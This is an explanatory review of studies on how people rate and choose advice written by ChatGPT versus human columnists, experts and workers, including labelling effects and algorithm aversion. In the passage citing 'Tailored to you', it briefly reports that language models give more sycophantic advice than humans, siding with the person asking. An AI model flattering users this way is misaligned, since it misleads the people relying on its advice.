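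Each participant read one dilemma and the two answers without knowing where either came from. They chose which answer was more balanced, more complete, more empathetic, more helpful and better. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one of the answers and asked participants which one it was. Finally, participants imagined having a social dilemma of their own and chose whether a human or a computer should answer it.

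| | Survey 1 | Survey 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 404 | 401 |
| Average length of ChatGPT's answers | 280.9 words | 143.2 words |
| Average length of columnists' answers | 142.2 words | 142.2 words |
| Answers preferred on all five qualities | ChatGPT's | ChatGPT's |
| Correctly identified the computer's answer | 54% | 49% |
| Wanted a human to answer their own question | 77% | 85% |

In the first survey, ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long as the columnists', so people might have preferred them for their length. For the second survey, the researchers told ChatGPT to use fewer words than the columnist had. People still preferred its answers on all five qualities, so length can't be the whole explanation.

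Participants did no better than chance at identifying the computer's answer. With about 400 people in each survey, the margin of error is roughly five percentage points, so some may have been slightly able to tell. The researchers departed from their planned analysis in both surveys, mainly in how they accounted for several people judging the same dilemma. ChatGPT's lead was large enough that this is unlikely to matter.

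### What the preference for a human means

The final question asked participants to choose between "a human" and "a computer", without mentioning a columnist or ChatGPT. Some participants may have pictured a wise friend, and others a program much worse than GPT-4. They also couldn't answer that they didn't mind, so the 77% and 85% may include people with only a slight preference.

Participants had rated answers to a stranger's dilemma, but the final question was about their own. Someone could think ChatGPT had written the better reply and still want a person to hear their problem, because part of what they want from advice may be another person's attention.

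Participants also never learned which answer was ChatGPT's, so those who preferred it could go on believing that a human had written it. Howe and colleagues point out that these people might have been more willing to take their own questions to ChatGPT if they had known.

However, participants don't seem to have assumed that the computer wrote the worse answer. They generally preferred ChatGPT's answers, so that assumption would have led most of them to think the computer wrote the columnist's answer, and well below 50% would have guessed correctly. Their preference for a human may therefore come from more than a belief that computers write worse advice.

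It is also unclear whether the preference was a mistake, because the only evidence that ChatGPT's advice was better is that people liked it more. Such ratings can depend on who is judging. In *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg (2026) showed 123 young Norwegians and 31 health professionals unlabelled answers to young people's questions. The young people rated ChatGPT's answers more relevant and useful than answers written by professionals. The health professionals had no strong preference and often found ChatGPT's answers too detailed or lacking in empathy.

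People may also like advice because it flatters them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which language models gave more sycophantic advice than humans did, siding more readily with the person asking. Sycophancy may have had less effect on Howe's participants, who were judging advice given to someone else.

### When people know who wrote the advice

People can think less of advice when they are told it came from an AI. In *Me vs. the machine?*, Osborne and Bailey (2025) first asked people whether they would prefer advice from an AI (0) or a human (100) on each of ten topics. The preference for a human was strongest for relationships, which averaged 80.6. People leaned towards AI only for technology and software, which averaged 46.1.

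The researchers then asked ChatGPT and 95 online workers for advice about a dating problem. One group rated ChatGPT's advice and a worker's advice without knowing the source of either. In a separate study, everyone read the same advice from ChatGPT, but the researchers told some of them that another online worker had written it. The average ratings were:

| | Worker's advice, no label | ChatGPT's advice, no label | ChatGPT's advice, labelled as a worker's | ChatGPT's advice, labelled as ChatGPT's |
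|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 5.23 | 5.89 | 5.85 | 5.30 |
| Quality | 4.98 | 6.02 | 5.74 | 5.41 |
| Authenticity | 5.62 | 6.01 | 5.78 | 5.02 |

The ChatGPT label lowered all three ratings and made people less likely to recommend following the advice. The labelled advice still scored higher for quality, but lower for authenticity, than the workers' advice had in the earlier study. This comparison is rough because different people gave the ratings, and all the ChatGPT ratings are of a single piece of advice.

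Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, found a stronger link between ratings and beliefs about authorship, but did not use labels. They asked 43 Swedish mental health clinicians, fewer than the planned 64, to compare GPT-4's answers with those of experts in a newspaper advice column and guess who had written each. The clinicians guessed correctly only 45% of the time, and 93.55% preferred the answer they believed was an expert's. Believing that an expert had written an answer may have made them like it more, or they may have assumed that an expert wrote the answer they liked. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

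In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) varied the label and the writing independently to separate their effects. They used 50 pieces of relationship advice by GPT-4 and 50 by people, choosing those that earlier readers had found most human. Participants saw labels that were sometimes false.

In their first experiment, with 641 people, GPT-4's advice scored 4.02 out of 5 for overall quality and the human advice 3.58. Whether the advice was labelled as human or AI made no significant difference. But the researchers had to exclude nearly a third of the original participants because they failed to recall what the instructions said about who wrote the advice. For the second experiment, with 500 people, the researchers repeated the label on every page. Advice labelled as human then scored 3.91, compared with 3.60 for advice labelled as AI.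 The actual author still made more difference, with GPT-4's advice scoring 4.05 and the human advice 3.46.

If Howe's participants had learned who wrote each answer, they would have been in a similar position to people who saw true labels. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, GPT-4's advice scored 3.91 when correctly labelled, and human advice scored 3.64. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) also found that people preferred an AI's empathetic responses when they knew who had written them. So Howe's participants might well have kept their high opinion of ChatGPT's answers. It is harder to predict whether they would then have taken their own questions to it.

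### When people have to choose

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) gave people a real version of the choice that Howe's participants only imagined. In three of their four studies, participants read about an event, such as a father's death, and pictured it happening to them. They then chose between a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI", and received a sympathetic reply from that source. In the fourth, participants described six situations from their own lives, chose a source for each, and later received replies to one or two of them.

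Participants chose the human 57.1%, 57.8%, 62.1% and 58.4% of the time in the four studies. Yet in every study they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic or higher in overall quality, even though they knew an AI had written them. So the combination that Howe and colleagues found also appears when people make real choices and know the source.

The preference for humans looks weaker in Wenger's studies than in Howe's surveys, but the percentages measure different things. Howe's participants each made one choice, while Wenger's each made 6 to 20 and could try both sources. Some may have picked the AI occasionally out of curiosity. If we count people instead of choices, 48% to 72% of Wenger's participants, depending on the study, chose the human most of the time, and 11% to 26% mostly chose the AI. The rest chose each equally often.

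Having read the AI's replies can't fully explain the weaker preference, because participants in the fourth study made all their choices before reading any reply. The replies offered sympathy instead of advice, and most of the human ones came from research assistants or online workers. More people might have chosen a reply from a respected columnist.

Festor and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Rubin and colleagues in which participants were willing to wait significantly longer for a human response even though they could have had an AI's immediately.

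Outside experiments, a human adviser may be expensive, slow or unavailable, so people who would prefer one may still use AI. In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice, as Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. *Tailored to you* cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations with it.

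### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers argued about whether people resist advice from machines before ChatGPT existed. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, complained that other researchers cited the 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues as proof of a general distrust of algorithms. The control groups in that paper had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and they chose its forecasts more often than a human's.

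Logg and colleagues found that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, the opposite of aversion. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the true figure. They moved 45% of the way towards it when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. People also gave more weight to algorithms when predicting how popular songs would be and how attractive one person would find another.

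This appreciation weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters also relied less on algorithms than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be confidence in one's own judgement.

Both reactions can occur in the same experiment. In the crowd-counting experiments by Bogert and colleagues, people gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's than to the same advice labelled as the average guess of 5,000 people, especially when the crowds in the photographs were hard to count. But when the advice was wrong, the weight they gave it fell by more if they thought it came from an algorithm.

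The type of task also matters. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis covering more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants. People favoured AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not need a personal approach, such as predicting product sales. People facing a dilemma of their own might want an adviser who understands their circumstances, which fits the answers Howe's participants gave.

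The aversion to AI is small when averaged over many tasks. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation against AI. They argue that resistance to AI is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it. Howe's figures of 77% and 85% come from a question with two options, asked in 2023, so people might answer differently now, or if the question named a particular AI system.

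### Following advice labelled as AI

*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people use advice differently depending on whether it is labelled as coming from humans or an AI, using a task with correct answers. The researchers asked 295 people to judge whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance supposedly from either humans or an AI, but the researchers had invented it, and it was right exactly half the time.

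| Guidance labelled as | Agreed with right guidance | Agreed with wrong guidance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 76.3% | 44.8% | 66% |
| Human | 75.5% | 41.8% | 67% |

People showed no sign of aversion to the AI. They agreed with the guidance about equally often whichever label it had, and neither overall agreement nor accuracy differed significantly.

Participants agreed with the guidance more often when it was right, and Pearson and colleagues concluded from this that they used it strategically. But participants could also judge the faces for themselves, and people in an earlier study who had no guidance were right about 67% of the time. At that accuracy, participants who ignored the guidance would still have agreed with it about 67% of the time when it was right and 33% of the time when it was wrong. The actual rates were each about 10 percentage points higher, which suggests that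 the guidance influenced people about as much when it was wrong as when it was right.

However, among people who received guidance labelled as AI, those with less negative views of AI had lower d′ scores, meaning they were worse at telling right guidance from wrong. Pearson and colleagues describe d′ as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones, but they calculated it from how often people agreed with each kind of guidance. The group's average d′ was 0.87, and it was 0.19 lower for each point more favourable on a five-point attitude scale.

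The researchers found no such relationship among people who received guidance labelled as human, and they suggest that AI guidance may be unusually likely to bias people. Finding a relationship in only one group is weaker evidence for this than directly testing the difference between the groups. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the people who viewed AI more favourably may explain their lower scores.

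Guidance that is right half the time on a question with two possible answers is no better than chance, so relying on it could not improve anyone's accuracy. If the system were usually right, people who view AI favourably might benefit overall from following its advice, even though some of it would be wrong.
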